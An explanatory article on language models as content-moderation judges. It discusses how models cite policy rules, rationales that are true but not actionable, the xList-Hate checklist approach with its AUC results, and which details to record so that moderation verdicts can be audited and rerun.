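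In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) divided Bluesky's policy into 177 rules. They asked several models to classify posts that Bluesky had labelled and to quote the policy. Gemma 4 never cited 50% of the rules and Qwen 3.5 never cited 48%, including 40% that neither cited. Some of these rules may not have applied to any of the posts, so the results don't prove that the models ignored them. But an operator can use the results to choose which rules to test with specially written examples.

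When the two models gave a post the same label, they tended to cite the same rules (the rank correlation of how often they cited each rule was 0.82). When their labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For example, Gemma labelled a vulgar insult to Christ as intolerance, citing the attack on Christians, while Qwen labelled it merely rude because of the language. The citations show what the models disagreed about but not which was right. Two of the researchers judged which model's label the policy better supported, but their agreement was low (kappa 0.25).

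### True reasons that don't help

Even a true rationale can mislead the person it is meant to help. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A model explains only that the assets are too high. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home.

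Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations of refusals from 20 models. In cases with several reasons for refusal, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete reason named nothing the applicant could change to get a different decision. For the five frontier models, 92% to 99% of explanations named changes that could work. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did not identify the unhelpful explanations, but an AI judge could identify them when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

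The same problem affects moderation. If a post contains both a slur and a threat, a user who is told only about the slur will remove the slur and have the post blocked again. The explanation should therefore list every violation that would be enough on its own to block the post. This is easy if the system records a separate answer for each rule, as a checklist does.

### Ten questions instead of one

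A checklist replaces one broad question with several narrow ones and combines the answers by an explicit rule. *xList-Hate*, published by Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) in February, uses ten yes-or-no questions about a text. They ask whether it:

1. targets a protected group
2. is derogatory or hostile
3. contains a slur
4. dehumanizes or vilifies the group
5. blames the group for society's problems
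6. calls for discrimination or exclusion
7. threatens or wishes harm
8. encourages violence
9. endorses the hateful message instead of quoting or mocking it
10. would make members of the group feel attacked

A language model answers each of the ten questions in a separate call, without seeing its other answers. The model is never asked whether the text is hate speech. A decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no branches, then turns the answers into a verdict. An algorithm derived the tree's rule from labelled texts, rather than the researchers writing it by hand, and the rule stays the same for every new text.

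The study reports AUC, not accuracy. The table compares results from a direct question about hate speech with results from the checklist, for the smallest model and one of the larger ones. The checklist figures come from trees trained on datasets other than the one tested.

| Dataset | Mistral 24B, direct | Mistral 24B, checklist | Llama 3 1B, direct | Llama 3 1B, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
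| ETHOS | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| HateCheck | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HateXplain | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Stormfront | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The checklist helped the larger model a lot and the smallest hardly at all. Splitting the question may not explain the whole gain, because the checklist prompts included examples and the tree was trained on labelled texts, while the direct prompt had neither advantage. As in the condition-by-condition test on harmful images, the researchers changed both the judge's method and the information available to it.

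The stronger comparison is with models trained directly on labelled hate speech. Girón and colleagues trained eight language models on each of three datasets and tested them on the others. They conclude that the checklist is more robust when the data changes, but this rests mainly on the ratio of the AUC on a new dataset to the AUC on the original one. A method can score well on that ratio by doing badly on the original data. The directly trained models had the higher average AUC across the new datasets in 16 of the 24 comparisons. The checklist was clearly better in some cases, such as Mistral 24B after training on HateXplain, where its average AUC was 0.90 against 0.66.

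So the main argument for the checklist is that people can inspect it. Inspection also reveals a weakness in the learned rule. Slurs, threats, dehumanizing language and endorsement strongly influenced the trees, but whether the text targets a protected group had very little influence, although the definition of hate speech depends on it. Girón and colleagues explain this by noting that dehumanizing language nearly always targets such a group. That explanation is less convincing for threats, since people threaten each other for many reasons. An operator with a written policy could set the rule by hand and require a protected target.

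### Tracing a disputed verdict

Suppose an image generator produces a picture of a history lesson in which a teacher points to an old antisemitic poster. A judge flags the picture, but a human reviewer disagrees. The checklist has three questions, and the rule is to flag an image only if all three answers are yes.

| Question | Judge | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the image refer to a protected group? | Yes | Yes |
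| Does it show something demeaning about the group? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it endorse that idea? | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Discriminatory | Not discriminatory |

Only the third answer is in dispute, so the operator can test that question on other pictures of classrooms, museums and news reports. A judge that answered one broad question might have given the rationale "contains an antisemitic caricature", which is true but doesn't reveal the mistake.

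If the checklist had no question about endorsement, both remaining answers would be correct and the picture would still be flagged. An auditor checking the answers one by one would find nothing wrong. A missing question can also let harmful images through. A checklist that covers only symbols, slurs and insults would pass a picture that demeans people through the roles it gives them.

*xList-Hate* may contain a real example of a missing question. One text contains a racial slur in a form that some Black speakers use casually among themselves. Human annotators labelled the text not hateful, the checklist classified it as hateful, and Girón and colleagues treat the human label as a clear mistake. But the checklist has no question about reclaimed slurs, so the annotators may have been right for a reason that the checklist can't represent.

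In another case, the tree classified a violent song lyric as not hateful, although the human label was hateful. The path shows that the model found slurs and a wish for harm but no endorsement by the speaker. But the tree gave this verdict a probability of only 0.51, so a slightly different threshold would have reversed it even if every answer stayed the same.

Because the verdict follows mechanically from the answers, the path through the tree accurately shows how they produced it. Each answer is still a model's judgment, with the usual problems, and more questions create more chances for error. For example, assume there are ten questions and the errors are independent. If each answer has a 2% chance of being a false "yes", a rule that flags any "yes" will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless items. If all ten answers must be "yes" and the model recognizes each condition 95% of the time, the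 rule will catch only about 60% of harmful items.

### What to record

Rerunning a verdict requires everything that went into it. Public moderation logs such as Bluesky's contain the post and its label, which are only part of the necessary record.

| Record | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Item | The exact text or image file that the model received, after any resizing or cutting |
| Policy text | The full wording in the prompt, not just a title or link |
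| Prompt | All instructions and examples, in order |
| Model version | The exact version and, for open models, the numerical precision of the weights |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, software and date |
| Raw output | The complete response, with probabilities if available |
| Threshold | The cut-off, plus any rule for combining answers |

The record needs to include the policy that the judge received, which can differ from the one the operator wrote. SafeVision, the image judge from Xu and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite the operator's policy into a more structured prompt. The policy's level of detail can also affect how much gets flagged. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to short label definitions roughly halved the share of ordinary posts that models flagged. They had to take these rules from Bluesky's automated system because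 the rules for its human moderators are not public.

Small technical choices can also affect the results. Arunkumar stored the weights of open models in 4-bit form to save memory. For two of the models, using 8-bit weights instead changed the share of explanations that named a workable change by up to 9 percentage points. In *xList-Hate*, when the model refuses to answer or gives an unreadable answer, the software chooses "Yes" or "No", whichever the model assigns the higher probability. A record that kept only the final "Yes" would not show that the model had refused.

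Girón and colleagues name the exact model files they used and give their instructions and tree settings, so others can download the same models and repeat most of the work. Wang and Song used hosted models, so they could record only the service, model names, dates (24 and 25 September 2026) and the settings they controlled. They left the amount of reasoning at each provider's default, which the provider could change later. Arunkumar could not set the temperature of the hosted frontier models.

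### When a hosted version disappears

Once a provider withdraws a hosted version, nobody outside the company can get a new verdict from it. With a good record, people can still review the item and the policy, apply a different threshold to a saved score, or recompute a checklist verdict from the saved answers. If someone finds that the third answer about the history lesson was wrong, they can correct it and apply the rule again without the model.

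But without the original model, they can no longer find out whether the judge would have given the same verdict twice, what it would have done without the feature its rationale cited, or whether a hidden cue influenced it, even if they kept the prompt and settings. They also can't recover scores that nobody saved. A newer version from the same provider is no substitute, because it may give a different verdict for different reasons.

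With an open model, these tests remain possible as long as someone keeps the weights and software, although different hardware may change a few close verdicts. With a hosted model, the operator has to run them before the provider withdraws that version. For a serious decision such as a permanent ban, the operator could save several repeat runs and at least one run with the cited feature removed. The provider could also keep old versions available to auditors for as long as users can appeal.
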